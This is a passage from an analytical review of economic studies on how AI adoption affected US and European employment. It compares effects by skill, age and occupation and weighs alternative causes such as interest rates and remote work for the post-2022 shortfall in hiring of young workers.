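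Without the instrument, the estimate is −0.24, less than a sixth as large. Bonfiglioli and colleagues think the comparison without the instrument hides AI's negative effect on employment because thriving places both hire more workers and adopt more AI. That is plausible, but a big difference between the two estimates would also appear if the instrument affected employment other than through AI.

They defend the instrument by arguing that the growth of AI professions in an industry was unrelated to shocks in any one local economy. Having many industries helps, because unrelated shocks to different industries tend to cancel out. Huang's European data cover only 27. Bonfiglioli and colleagues also ran several checks:

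- AI adoption after 2000 did not predict employment changes between 1980 and 2000.
- The estimate hardly moved when they controlled for local exposure to growth in software, computers and communication equipment.
- It remained negative when they dropped the industries with the fastest growth in AI professions, where firms are more likely to produce AI than to use it.
- A measure based on data scientists alone gave an effect of almost exactly the same size.

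They also calculated that the data would be consistent with no effect only if the instrument's direct effect on employment were at least 60% as large as the effect of a comparable change in AI adoption. Small violations would not overturn the result, but one of that size is possible given how far apart the direct and instrumental estimates are.

#### Who gained and who lost

Bonfiglioli and colleagues call workers without a bachelor's degree low-skilled and those with one high-skilled. Almost all of the job loss was among workers without a degree. Production workers lost jobs whether or not they had a degree, but outside production only workers without a degree lost jobs.

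The near-zero average effect for graduates combines a gain in science, technology, engineering and mathematics (STEM) jobs, such as programming, with an estimated loss of similar size in other graduate jobs, such as accounting. The loss just misses significance at the 10% level.

The table groups occupations by initial pay and shows the change in employment per 100 residents over a decade for one standard deviation more AI adoption.

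| Occupations by pay | Change in employment |
|---|---|
| Lowest-paid fifth | −0.47 |
| Second fifth | −0.57 |
| Middle fifth | −0.16 |
| Fourth fifth | −0.18 |
| Highest-paid fifth | +0.39 |

Employment rose only in the best-paid tenth of occupations, by about 0.65, and fell by 0.27 in the tenth just below it.

Part of the gain at the top comes from how the study measures AI. The 19 AI professions are mostly STEM jobs, so adding programmers automatically raises both a place's measured AI adoption and its STEM employment. If about half of all residents work, one additional AI professional per 100 workers is roughly 0.5 additional jobs per 100 residents. The estimated gain in graduate STEM jobs is 0.58, so other scientists and engineers may account for very little of it. In the best-paid tenth of occupations, however, the gain is 1.04, about twice what the AI professionals alone could account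 for.

Bonfiglioli and colleagues examined how employment changed at different pay levels but left changes in wages for later research.

### Whether the two studies disagree

Huang concludes that AI hurt middle-skilled workers, much as earlier computers did. Bonfiglioli and colleagues conclude that AI hurt low-skilled workers most and did not contribute to job polarization. Much of this disagreement comes from how they divide workers into skill groups.

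Huang's results by education are compatible with those of Bonfiglioli and colleagues. Huang finds losses among people with a high school diploma or some college, and Bonfiglioli and colleagues count both groups as low-skilled because neither has a bachelor's degree. Both studies find little average effect on college graduates.

The occupation groups also overlap. Huang counts all sales and transport jobs as middle-skilled, including cashiers and people who move boxes by hand. Those jobs pay badly, so most of them would be in the bottom two fifths of a ranking by pay. If supermarkets in exposed places cut cashiers, Huang would record the loss as middle-skilled, while Bonfiglioli and colleagues would record it near the bottom of the pay ranking.

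The results by age are harder to reconcile. In Bonfiglioli and colleagues' data, workers aged 25 to 44 account for almost 88% of the loss, and those over 45 show none. Huang finds significant losses among people aged 16 to 25 and 46 to 55, weaker evidence of losses among those over 55, and nothing significant between 26 and 45. Different definitions of skill cannot explain this disagreement. It may arise because the two studies cover partly different years and measure AI differently, but it suggests that they are not simply detecting the same effect.

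Together, these studies provide moderate evidence that people without a degree did worse in places with more of the industries that adopted early AI, but much weaker evidence that AI particularly affected middle-skilled occupations.

### Demand for new skills and demand for AI skills

In *Bridging Skill Gaps for the Future*, Jaumotte, Kim and colleagues (2026) at the International Monetary Fund (IMF) used job adverts to measure local exposure. They report one result for all new skills and another for AI skills alone, and the two are easy to confuse.

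#### All new skills

Jaumotte and colleagues call a skill new if employers barely mentioned it in 2010 and 2011 but asked for it more often later. Examples include cloud computing, data visualization, social media marketing and remote healthcare. More than half of the new skills involve information technology, and AI accounts for nearly a third of those, so the measure mostly covers skills other than AI.

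They built a shift-share measure from each commuting zone's mix of occupations in 2000 and the national growth in demand for new skills in each occupation. Their instruments use early demand for these skills in California and the United Kingdom, where many of them first appeared. Between 2013 and 2023, a one percentage point increase in the share of job adverts asking for new skills raised average hourly wages by 2.3% and employment by 1.3%.

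High-skilled occupations gained the most in wages and employment. Low-skilled occupations also gained, probably because better-paid residents spent more on local services. The effects were smaller and not statistically significant for the two middle-skilled groups, white-collar jobs such as clerical work and blue-collar jobs such as production. These results are consistent with no gain for middle-skilled occupations, but also with a modest one.

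A similar analysis of Germany from 2019 to 2023 found a 0.9% wage gain and no significant effect on employment. Germany has too few local labor markets for the study to provide much evidence on individual skill groups.

#### AI skills alone

The other analysis follows US commuting zones before and after employers there began asking for AI skills. Jaumotte and colleagues divide occupations by AI exposure and by complementarity, meaning how far AI is likely to help workers rather than take over their work. About 30% of US employment is in occupations with high exposure and low complementarity.

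Five years after AI skills appeared, employment in these occupations was 6.3% lower, relative to other regions, for each percentage-point increase in demand for AI skills. Demand rose by 0.57 points, which implies a loss of about 3.6%. Employment did not change significantly in highly exposed occupations with high complementarity, or overall.

The overall effect on wages was insignificant, though pay in the high-exposure, low-complementarity group was modestly lower two to three years after AI skills arrived. By contrast, in US job adverts from 2020 to 2024, employers offered over 8% more per hour for people who could develop AI and about 2% more for people who could use it, compared with similar vacancies. Employers can pay more for AI skills even when total employment in the town does not grow.

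Jaumotte and colleagues say the 3.6% result is a concern for white-collar middle-skilled jobs, but also for young workers and some IT specialists, whom most rankings would call high-skilled, so it is not an estimate for middle-skilled workers alone. It also does not measure the effect of ChatGPT, because AI skills must have arrived well before ChatGPT's release in late 2022 in any place with five years of data after their arrival.

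Employment in occupations with low AI exposure was also about 4% to 5% lower one year and three years after AI skills arrived, and not significantly different in other years. Jaumotte and colleagues suggest that job losses in exposed occupations may have spread to the rest of the local economy. These places may also have had other problems at the time, in which case AI may not have caused all of the decline in the exposed occupations.

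### Industries around the release of ChatGPT

*AI, Output, and Employment* (Johnston and Makridis, 2026) found the opposite sign from the studies of commuting zones. The paper uses records covering almost all US employers from 2017 to 2024 and divides the economy into cells, each an industry in one state. A cell's exposure depends on the occupations it employed before the pandemic. For example, oil companies in Texas and Oklahoma have different proportions of programmers and bid writers, so AI should affect them differently.

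They remove anything that affects a whole state or a whole industry in a given year. Suppose oil employment grows by 6% in Texas and 2% in Oklahoma, while employment in other industries grows by 3% in Texas and 1% in Oklahoma. Texas oil is 4 points ahead, but 2 of those points reflect faster growth in Texas generally. Only the remaining 2 points count toward the effect of Texas oil's higher exposure. (These growth rates are invented.)

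Makridis and Johnston report in a ProMarket article about the study that a one-standard-deviation increase in exposure had raised employment by 3.9% and the total wage bill by 4.8% as of 2024. Employment rose by about 4% where AI probably needs a person to work with it. Where AI can do tasks on its own, exposure had no significant effect on employment, and total wages fell slightly.

#### Wages by education

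Makridis and Johnston measured hourly wages separately, using the Census Bureau's American Community Survey. By 2023–2024, wages were 1.0% to 1.1% higher for each standard deviation of exposure. They were 1.4% higher for college graduates and 0.46% higher for other workers, which is 63 cents an hour for a graduate earning $45 an hour and about 12 cents for a non-graduate earning $25. The article includes no standard errors for these two estimates, so it is unclear how confident we can be in the difference.

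This comparison, like Huang's results by education, is between workers with and without a degree, so it provides no direct evidence on middle-skilled occupations. It also measures pay, so it does not show which group took the additional jobs.

Output rose by roughly 10%, more than pay did. If wages were initially 60% of output, a 4.8% rise in the wage bill equals 2.9% of the original output, so workers received about 29 cents of each extra dollar. Makridis and Johnston say labor's share of output fell by five percentage points per standard deviation of exposure. With a starting share of 60%, however, their figures imply a fall to about 57%, which is closer to three points.

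#### Gains that began in 2021

The gains in output and employment began in 2021, before ChatGPT existed. Makridis and Johnston attribute them to earlier business tools such as GitHub Copilot, which helps programmers write code, and Jasper, which writes marketing copy. But these tools were very new in 2021, so they seem unlikely to have raised employment across whole industries so quickly.

The pandemic is another possible explanation, because the move to remote work raised employment in highly exposed occupations in 2020 and 2021. The controls account for a national boom in finance or a boom throughout Texas, but they would not account for an advantage that the Texas oil industry had over Oklahoma's because more of its workers could work remotely.

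Makridis, Highfill and Samuels, in *AI Utilization and Economic Performance*, also compare industries within states, but they use workers' own reports of using AI. Where workers used more AI, output grew more strongly after 2020. Employment was also higher, but that estimate was imprecise. They describe these estimates as descriptive, not causal. A growing company may have more money for AI tools, so growth could lead to AI use.

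#### Why industries and places give different answers

The industry results do not directly contradict the losses in commuting zones. Johnston and Makridis study later years and measure what AI could do in each occupation, while Huang and Bonfiglioli et al. use estimates of actual adoption. The comparisons also differ in how they treat losses in other industries. If automation in a city's banks leads local restaurants to cut jobs, a comparison of commuting zones includes that loss, but Johnston and Makridis's controls would remove much of it as part of the state's overall trend.

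Employment gains also seem to depend on worker mobility. Makridis and Johnston found gains in states where workers changed jobs often before AI arrived, but an effect close to zero in states with low turnover.

#### Early-career hiring

A 2026 study by Lee Tucker also compares industries within states, but looks at early-career hiring. According to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators* (2026), Tucker found that this hiring fell in more exposed cells immediately after ChatGPT's release, though after adjustment some of the decline may have started earlier.

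Early-career hiring can fall while total employment rises. Suppose an industry with 1,000 workers loses 200 people in a year and hires 240, of whom 60 are starting their careers. The next year it loses 150 and hires 200, of whom 40 are starting their careers. Employment grows by 40 in the first year and 50 in the second, but early-career hiring falls by a third. Payroll records suggest a similar split between young and experienced workers. But early-career hiring includes workers from different skill groups, so Tucker's result does not show whether middle-skilled or high-skilled occupations are hiring fewer beginners.

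## Payroll records since the release of ChatGPT

Payroll records list each worker's age, job title and employer every month, so they can show which employers have stopped hiring beginners and for which jobs. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses records up to June 2026 from ADP, the largest US payroll company. It finds no widespread job loss in AI-exposed occupations since ChatGPT's release in November 2022. But employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in those occupations has fallen well behind that of people the same age in other jobs.

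Employment changes differed most clearly by AI exposure in occupations with few graduates, which include many clerical jobs. In occupations where most workers have a degree, employment fell by similar amounts across exposure levels.

### How job titles become exposure quintiles

ADP handles payroll for firms that employ more than 26 million people. Brynjolfsson and colleagues use a balanced panel of firms with records in every month from January 2021 to June 2026. They count full-time employees under 70, which gives 3.5 to 5 million workers a month. This prevents a change in ADP's client list from looking like a change in employment, but it leaves out firms that opened or closed during that period. Employment in the panel grew about twice as fast as total US payroll employment, probably because all of these firms survived.

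ADP's researchers assign each of more than 7,000 job titles to a standard occupation. Brynjolfsson and colleagues give each occupation its beta score from Eloundou and colleagues and sort the occupations into exposure quintiles. The number of workers differs greatly between quintiles. In a monthly dashboard based on the same method, the Stanford Digital Economy Lab reports that 38.3% of the sample worked in the most exposed quintile in November 2022 and only 6.4% in the least exposed.

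| Exposure quintile | Some of the larger occupations in the ADP data |
|---|---|
| 1 (least exposed) | Warehouse laborers, housekeepers, home health aides, plumbers |
| 2 | Nursing assistants, stock clerks, welders, electricians |
| 3 | Registered nurses, truck drivers, retail salespeople, schoolteachers |
| 4 | Sales managers, lawyers, financial analysts, shipping clerks |
| 5 (most exposed) | Customer service representatives, accountants, software developers, receptionists |

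The top two exposure quintiles each include both middle-skilled and high-skilled occupations, so results for a quintile do not show what happened to either skill group separately. The most exposed jobs listed in *AI and Labor Market Trends* (Chandar, 2026) also come from both groups, and include mathematicians, court reporters and proofreaders.

Some of the matching is probably wrong. Chief executives are the largest occupation in the top quintile, ahead of customer service representatives, which is implausible for any large group of firms.

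Job titles are also missing for about 30% of the sample. Brynjolfsson and colleagues fill these gaps with the same worker's most recent title or, if there is none, the next one. Employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed quintile fell by 12% with this method, by 7% when they used only earlier titles, and by 8% when they filled no gaps. Employment in the least exposed quintiles grew with all three methods. One possible reason for the larger decline with the first method is that three and a half years of later records can fill gaps in November 2022 but not in June 2026, so the method would add more workers at the start than at the end. It would do the same in less exposed jobs, so the difference between the two groups may be more reliable than the decline itself.

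### The 19% shortfall among young workers

Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment in the panel rose by about 6% overall and by about 4% in the most exposed quintile. If AI had already displaced large numbers of workers of all ages at these firms, the displacement should be visible in these figures.

The results for 22- to 25-year-olds are very different. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that their employment fell by about 11% in the two most exposed quintiles and rose by about 10% in the other three. For every 100 young workers in exposed jobs in November 2022, there were 89 in June 2026. If exposed jobs had grown as fast as the others, there would have been 110. The shortfall is

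$$1 - \frac{0.89}{1.10} \approx 0.19$$

or 19%. This is a relative estimate, and the number of young people in exposed jobs fell by only 11%.

For every 100 young workers employed in November 2022, about 57 were in the two most exposed quintiles and 43 in other jobs. By June 2026 there were about 50.7 young workers in the exposed jobs and 47.3 in the others, so total employment of young workers fell by only 2%.

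Some of the shortfall may come from young people who wanted an exposed job but took a less exposed one, since each of them lowers employment in the first group and raises it in the second. If all 4.3 of the extra workers in less exposed jobs would otherwise have been in exposed ones, exposed employment would have been 55.0 without this diversion, and the true shortfall would be about 8%. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found no meaningful change in how often workers switch between exposure quintiles, but this does not rule out diversion among people looking for their first job.

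Older workers show no comparable gap. Employment of 35- to 49-year-olds in the two most exposed quintiles grew by about 10%. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab found faint signs of the same gap among workers up to age 34. Workers aged 22 to 25 made up only 7.4% of its sample, so their losses barely affect the totals.

The decline is also spread across many occupations. Employment of 22- to 25-year-olds rose in about 60% of occupations in the least exposed quintile but only about 30% in the most exposed quintile.

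The shortfall was 15% in July 2025 and has grown since. The 16% decline that Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025) reported in an earlier version of the paper came from a regression that controlled for changes at each firm, so it is not part of this series. Brynjolfsson and colleagues call the newer figure a descriptive fact, not an estimate of AI's effect. The shortfall shrinks when they control for education, and the gap is smaller in national surveys. Exposed and unexposed jobs were also already diverging at times before ChatGPT.

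### Fewer hires, not more departures

Almost everyone who was 22 to 25 in November 2022 had left that age group by June 2026. The number of young workers in an occupation therefore depends heavily on how many new ones employers hire.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues count a hire when a worker appears at a firm that did not employ them the month before, and a departure when a worker is no longer at a firm that did. They divide the twelve-month total of each by the number of workers a year earlier. Both rates have fallen since 2022 at all ages and levels of exposure. Among young workers, the departure rate fell at least as much in highly exposed jobs as in the least exposed ones, whereas a wave of layoffs would have raised it. The employment gap between these jobs comes from hiring, which fell more in the highly exposed ones.

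A general slowdown in hiring could produce some of this divergence without AI. Exposed jobs are more likely to require a degree, so more people enter them at 22 or later, while a warehouse worker may have started at 18. If all employers hired less, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds would fall more in exposed jobs. Brynjolfsson and colleagues respond that the same divergence appears among 18- to 21-year-olds and in occupations with few graduates, where the usual age of entry differs less. This response is reasonable, but their sample of 18- to 21-year-olds is smaller and its numbers fluctuate.

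Layoffs may still matter for some high-skilled workers. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite a 2026 study in which Hyman and co-authors examined California unemployment claims and found suggestive evidence of more layoffs among college-educated workers in exposed jobs.

### Occupations with few graduates and with many

The most useful results for comparing skill groups are those split by education. Brynjolfsson and colleagues repeat their comparison separately for occupations where more than 70% of workers had a college degree in 2017 and for those where fewer than 30% did.

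In the occupations with many graduates, employment fell overall, and the difference between more and less exposed occupations was much smaller than in the full sample. In the occupations with few graduates, employment rose overall, growing in the least exposed occupations but falling in the most exposed. There, the gap also appeared among older workers, up to age 30. Both patterns come from charts without standard errors, so it is unclear how precisely they measure the difference between the two groups.

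#### High-skilled occupations

A decline that barely depends on exposure to AI is weak evidence that AI caused it. Demand for young graduates may have fallen for other reasons, or the pandemic may have disrupted their education.

But we should expect a smaller gap in this group even if AI had an effect. None of these occupations is in the least exposed quintile, and so few are in the second that Brynjolfsson and colleagues had to combine it with the third. The comparison is therefore between highly and moderately exposed jobs. The beta scores also date from 2023 and may be a poor measure of which professional work AI can do in 2026. If lawyers and financial analysts are now as exposed as accountants, AI could have affected all three and left only a small gap between them.

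The split also helps explain the 19% shortfall. Graduates make up at most 35% of any occupation in the least exposed quintile, so the headline comparison partly compares graduate jobs, where employment fell, with non-graduate jobs, where it rose.

#### Middle-skilled occupations

The exposed occupations with few graduates are typically office jobs, such as bank teller, file clerk, bookkeeping clerk and receptionist. Most are middle-skilled, and the gap suggests that young people are finding it harder to enter them. This fits the expectation that AI will continue the long decline in clerical work.

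It also fits the larger decline that Dominski and colleagues found among workers without a degree. They defined skill by the worker's own education, while Brynjolfsson and colleagues used the share of graduates in the occupation, so the results are similar across two data sets and two definitions. Both studies could still be wrong in the same way, because their comparisons among people without degrees are mostly between office work and physical or personal work.

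The under-30% group mixes low-skilled and middle-skilled jobs. Its less exposed occupations include housekeepers and home health aides as well as plumbers and electricians. This mix can distort the comparison. For example, if the less exposed workers were half electricians and half health aides, and employment fell by 5% for electricians but rose by 15% for health aides, less exposed employment would grow by 5%. If employment of clerks, who are more exposed, also fell by 5%, the gap would be 10 percentage points, even though the two middle-skilled jobs, clerk and electrician, had declined equally. Comparing clerks with skilled tradespeople alone would give better evidence on middle-skilled occupations.

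The split also leaves out occupations where 30% to 70% of workers are graduates. These probably include paralegals and registered nurses, who would fall in the upper middle of many rankings.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that experience protects workers less in jobs that need no degree, because the gap extends to age 30 in those jobs. This is plausible if receptionists learn less in their fifth year on the job than lawyers do. However, exposed clerical workers over 30 do not show the same losses, so the evidence applies to workers entering or early in their careers, not to middle-skilled workers in general.

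### Software developers and clerks

Software developers are the best-known case of a high-skilled occupation with falling entry-level employment. According to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's dashboard, employment of 22- to 25-year-old developers has fallen a lot since November 2022. It has fallen modestly among slightly older developers and grown among the rest.

Customer service representatives show a similar pattern, although their pay is very different and they usually need no degree. Their employment has fallen noticeably among workers up to age 30 and grown among older ones. By contrast, employment growth differs little by age among stock clerks, who are in the second least exposed quintile, and employment has grown more among the youngest home health aides than among older ones.

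Developers do not account for the overall shortfall. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues dropped all computer occupations, the estimated gap for young workers hardly changed.

Tellers, file clerks, bookkeeping clerks and receptionists are exposed to AI, but their jobs cannot be done from home, according to the remote-work classification that Brynjolfsson and colleagues use. Among all jobs that cannot be done from home, employment of young workers grew more slowly in those more exposed to AI, so remote work is unlikely to be the whole explanation for the slower growth. This result is for the group as a whole and may not hold for each of the four occupations. Online banking and digital records were also reducing the need for tellers and file clerks long before ChatGPT.

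Differences between men and women provide another clue about clerks and developers. Within the most exposed quintile, men are more concentrated in technical work such as software development. If exposed clerical jobs had done much worse than exposed technical jobs, young women should have a wider gap by exposure than young men. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab gives these annual growth rates for 22- to 25-year-olds since November 2022:

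| | Most exposed quintile | Least exposed quintile | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | −4.5% | +1.3% | −5.8 points |
| Men | −2.5% | +2.7% | −5.2 points |

The gaps are similar for men and women, which gives little sign that young clerks have fared much worse than young programmers. This test is indirect, because many men work in customer service and many women work in technical jobs.

### Automation and complementary use

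If AI caused the decline, the decline should be larger in occupations where people hand whole tasks to AI than in those where they use it for help. Brynjolfsson and colleagues test this with the Anthropic Economic Index.

They relate employment growth in each occupation to three measures at once: the share of the occupation's Claude conversations that are automation, the share that are complementary, and how much people use Claude for the occupation's tasks overall. The table shows the change in employment from November 2022 to June 2026 for each extra standard deviation in either share, with standard errors in brackets.

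| Age | Automation use | Complementary use |
|---|---|---|
| 22–25 | −9.8% (1.8) | +1.6% (2.1) |
| 26–30 | −3.6% (1.3) | +1.0% (1.9) |
| 31–34 | −1.7% (1.1) | +1.4% (1.5) |
| 35–40 | −1.4% (1.1) | +0.4% (1.4) |
| 41–49 | −0.8% (1.0) | +2.4% (1.0) |
| 50 and over | −0.6% (0.9) | +1.5% (0.8) |

The automation estimate for the youngest workers is more than five times its standard error, and the estimates shrink steadily with age. These figures use Claude records released in March 2025. With records released between September 2025 and April 2026, the estimate for the youngest workers is −8.4%, so the result does not depend on one batch of conversations.

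The evidence that complementary use helps experienced workers is much weaker. The gains are small, and only the estimate for ages 41 to 49 is significant at the 5% level in the table. That estimate is about the same with the later records of Claude use, but this is not independent confirmation because both estimates use the same employment data. For workers over 50, employment also grew 3.7% less per standard deviation of overall Claude use with the March 2025 records, which does not fit a simple account in which AI helps older workers.

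The labels are somewhat unstable. Supervisors of office staff are an example of heavy automation use in the March 2025 records but of heavy complementary use in the later ones. Maintenance and repair workers are near the top for complementary use in March 2025, although few can be doing much of their work with a chatbot. In the two lowest groups for complementary use, the average occupation accounts for less than 0.1% of Claude conversations, so a low score often means hardly anyone uses Claude for that job. The results are similar when Brynjolfsson and colleagues drop the occupations with little use.

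Automation use is common in both middle-skilled and high-skilled occupations. Receptionists and accountants are examples of heavy automation in the March 2025 records, and customer service representatives and accountants are examples in the later records. The results are good evidence of a difference by age, but Brynjolfsson and colleagues do not estimate them separately for the two skill groups.

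They also compare states by Claude use relative to the size of the labor force. In the states with the most use, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed quintile fell by about 19%, and the decline was smallest in the states with the least use. We would expect this if AI were the cause, but states that use a lot of AI probably also have more technology firms, and a slump in that industry could produce the same pattern.

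### Codified and tacit knowledge

One explanation for the difference by age is that AI is better at codified knowledge, which is found in textbooks and written procedures, than at tacit knowledge, which comes from practice. Codified knowledge includes accounting rules and programming syntax, and tacit knowledge includes knowing how to calm an angry client or when a machine sounds wrong. New graduates have mostly codified knowledge, so AI may be a closer substitute for them than for experienced colleagues.

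To test this, Brynjolfsson and colleagues used an OpenAI model, GPT-5.4-mini, to rate 7,514 job titles from their descriptions. Each job received one rating from 1 to 10 for how much it relies on codified knowledge and another for tacit knowledge. They averaged the ratings for each occupation and classed it as high or low on each scale, which gives four groups. This method is described in the paper's appendix, but the main text describes an index based largely on how much schooling, work experience and training a job requires, and it is not entirely clear how the two fit together.

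*No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) reports that employment fell among young workers in occupations that rely heavily on codified knowledge and rose among experienced workers in occupations that rely more on tacit knowledge.

The finding for young workers may mostly reflect education. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues account for the share of graduates in each occupation, the relationship between codified knowledge and young people's employment is no longer statistically significant. This is unsurprising, because people acquire codified knowledge through formal education, but it means the data cannot be used to distinguish an explanation based on codified knowledge from any other problem affecting graduate jobs. The relationship between tacit knowledge and the employment of experienced workers holds after the same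 adjustment, but it could reflect rising demand for managers or care workers for reasons unrelated to AI.

The distinction between codified and tacit knowledge does not closely match skill groups either. The instructions to the model classify law, programming and accounting as codified, along with recording and processing information, which is much of what clerks do. They classify mechanical and construction knowledge as tacit, along with management and counseling. If the theory is right, AI would put pressure on both young bookkeepers and young programmers, while electricians and experienced managers would be safer.

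## Other causes that could explain the post-2022 pattern

Around the time OpenAI released ChatGPT, interest rates rose sharply, many firms kept remote work after the pandemic, technology companies ended a hiring boom, and students whose education the pandemic had disrupted began to graduate. Any of these changes could have reduced hiring of young people in office jobs that also score high on AI exposure.

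In the payroll records, controlling for interest rates or remote work barely changes the gap between exposed and unexposed jobs. Controlling for education roughly halves the gap, and it is unclear how much of the half that disappears was an effect of AI.

### What the controls do to the payroll estimate

Brynjolfsson and colleagues compared employment growth across about 600 occupations from November 2022 to June 2026. For workers aged 22 to 25, growth was 17.9 percentage points lower in the most exposed quintile than in the least exposed. (The 19% shortfall is a different measure, which compares the top two quintiles with the other three.)

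They then added controls. For remote work, for example, they sorted occupations into five groups by how often employers offer it, and allowed each group its own average growth. The estimate is then based on comparing more and less exposed occupations with similar amounts of remote work. The 95% intervals below are calculated from the published standard errors.

| Controls | Gap in growth | Standard error | 95% interval |
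|---|---|---|---|
| None | −17.9 points | 3.6 | −25.0 to −10.8 |
| Interest-rate sensitivity | −17.8 points | 4.1 | −25.8 to −9.8 |
| Remote work | −15.2 points | 4.6 | −24.2 to −6.2 |
| Share of workers with a degree | −9.1 points | 5.3 | −19.5 to +1.3 |
| All three | −8.0 points | 5.7 | −19.2 to +3.2 |

Controlling for interest rates barely changes the gap. Controlling for remote work reduces it by 2.7 points, or 15%, and controlling for education reduces it by 8.8 points. Adding the interest-rate and remote-work controls to the education control reduces the gap by only another 1.1 points, so remote work and education probably account for some of the same decline.

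Adding the controls makes the estimate smaller and much less certain. The final estimate is not statistically significant, but its interval includes the original 17.9 points as well as zero, so it does not show that the effect is zero.

### Interest rates

The Federal Reserve raised interest rates by more than 5 percentage points between March 2022 and the summer of 2023, according to Axios' *The Fed may have crushed entry-level jobs more than AI* (2026). When borrowing becomes more expensive, firms postpone projects that take years to pay off, and hiring is one of the easiest costs to cut.

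Iscenko and Curto Millet (2026), in *Looking for the Ladder*, argue that rising interest rates explain most of the pattern. Both are economists at Google, which sells AI, though their data on job adverts come from an outside company. They found that adverts for the most exposed occupations peaked in March and April 2022, just as interest rates began to rise and more than six months before ChatGPT's release. They consider information, finance, and professional and technical services especially sensitive to the cost of capital. These industries employ about 38% of workers in the most exposed quintile, compared with less than 2% in the least exposed. If they are right, higher rates would mainly hurt high-skilled workers such as programmers and analysts, and clerks at the same firms.

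They also doubt that firms could have replaced staff with AI so quickly. Almost half of the decline among young software engineers and customer service workers had happened by June 2023. OpenAI did not launch ChatGPT Enterprise, its version with data protection for companies, until August 2023.

#### Why a hiring freeze looks like a problem for the young

A general hiring slowdown can shrink the youngest age group even if employers treat all ages alike. Iscenko and Curto Millet imagine an occupation with equal numbers of workers at every age from 22 to 65. For a year, it neither hires nor lays off anyone. The 25-year-olds turn 26 and no new 22-year-olds arrive, so the 22–25 group shrinks by a quarter. Older groups stay the same size because younger workers age into them. Adverts for junior and senior positions in exposed occupations fell roughly in parallel after early 2022, which is consistent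 with this explanation.

A single permanent cut in hiring can shrink an occupation's youngest age group for several years. This complicates Brynjolfsson and colleagues' reply that the gap kept widening long after interest rates peaked. Suppose an occupation normally hires 100 people a year, all aged 22, and permanently cuts this to 80. Over four years, its 22–25 group shrinks from 400 to 380, then 360, 340 and 320. If hiring had returned to 100 after two years, the group would have stopped shrinking at 360.

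The widening gap suggests that relative hiring stayed low, but the cause did not necessarily grow stronger. Continued low hiring is still a problem for the interest-rate explanation, because rates stabilized and then fell. In practice, young workers also quit and employers replace them, so employment should respond faster than in this example.

#### The reply from the payroll researchers

In *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) responded with earlier estimates by Zens, Böck and Zörner of how strongly occupations react to interest rates. On average, AI-exposed jobs are less sensitive to rates than other jobs. Construction, for example, is very sensitive but has little AI exposure. If this held after 2022, higher rates should have reduced employment more for building workers than for clerks, narrowing the gap between these two middle-skilled groups.

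Young workers in the most exposed jobs also did worse than average both in occupations that are sensitive to interest rates and in those that are not. This is decent evidence against a simple interest-rate explanation, but the data on rate sensitivity use broader occupational categories than the AI scores and do not separate young workers from old. They also come from rate changes before 2020 and mostly reflect effects on industries that produce goods, so they could easily miss what happened when software companies lost access to cheap financing in 2022. Iscenko and Curto Millet cite the same research to support their own case, because it found that rate changes particularly affect workers whose tasks are easy to automate.

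Brynjolfsson and colleagues conclude that causes other than AI were at least partly responsible for the decline among young workers in exposed jobs before 2024. When they compared these workers with young workers in less exposed jobs at the same firm in the same month, a notable decline appeared only in 2024. This comparison removes shocks that affect a whole firm equally, such as a companywide hiring freeze. A decline starting in 2024 fits the pace at which firms adopted AI better than an earlier one does, but these within-firm estimates are sensitive to how the researchers process the data.

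#### Unemployment claims and the federal funds rate

Frank, Javadian Sabet and colleagues (2026), in *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT*, tested the interest-rate explanation differently. They used US unemployment insurance records from January 2015 to October 2025 to estimate the share of workers claiming benefits in each of 22 broad occupation groups. This share is normally lower in exposed groups. In their model, it is 66% lower in a fully exposed group than in an unexposed one when the federal funds rate is zero, but only 19% lower when the rate is 5%.

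The estimate that ignored this relationship showed a large and highly significant rise in claims among exposed workers after ChatGPT's release. Allowing for it made the estimate negative and no longer significant.

Researchers who ignore interest rates could therefore mistake the effect of rates for the effect of AI. They could also mistake the effect of AI for the effect of rates. The federal funds rate exceeded 3% in only two months before ChatGPT's release, so high rates and the availability of ChatGPT almost completely overlap in these data. Frank and colleagues acknowledge this overlap and do not claim that rates caused the change.

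### Remote work

Lambert and Schindler (2026), in *The Broken Ladder*, think remote work made beginners less attractive to employers. Beginners need supervision, which is harder at a distance, and they may learn more slowly without experienced colleagues nearby. In a simplified version of their model, the value of a junior worker to a firm is

$$V_J = \frac{n + \lambda V_S}{r + \lambda + \delta}$$

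where $n$ is the yearly profit from a junior after paying for wages and supervision, $\lambda$ is the rate at which juniors become seniors, $V_S$ is the value of a senior, $r$ is the discount rate and $\delta$ is the rate at which juniors leave.

Suppose $n$ is \$2,000, $V_S$ is \$60,000, $\lambda$ is 0.3, $r$ is 0.05 and $\delta$ is 0.15. A junior is then worth \$40,000. If slower learning reduces $\lambda$ to 0.2, the value falls to \$35,000. If extra supervision also turns the yearly profit into a loss of \$2,000, it falls to \$25,000. When juniors and seniors are equally costly to recruit, the junior share of hiring is $V_J/(V_J + V_S)$, so these changes would reduce it from 40% to 29%. (The dollar amounts and rates are invented.)

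An effect of remote work would reach any office job where remote work is common, and most of those jobs are high-skilled. Middle-skilled clerical jobs matter too. When Lambert and Schindler left out office and administrative workers, their main remote-work estimate shrank by about a fifth, the largest change from dropping any occupation group.

#### Testing remote work and AI together

Lambert and Schindler used 243 million records of new hires and 407 million job adverts from the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and Australia, covering 2017 to 2025. They measured remote work in each occupation by the share of its adverts in 2021 and 2022 that offered at least one day a week at home. This share has a rank correlation of 0.77 with AI exposure.

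The table shows how much the junior share of new hires fell after 2022 for each extra standard deviation of exposure, in percentage points.

| Comparison | Remote work alone | Remote work, controlling for AI | AI alone | AI, controlling for remote work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occupations within states | −1.69 | −1.42 | −1.34 | −0.41 |
| Occupation groups within firms | −1.88 | −1.57 | −1.59 | −0.45 |

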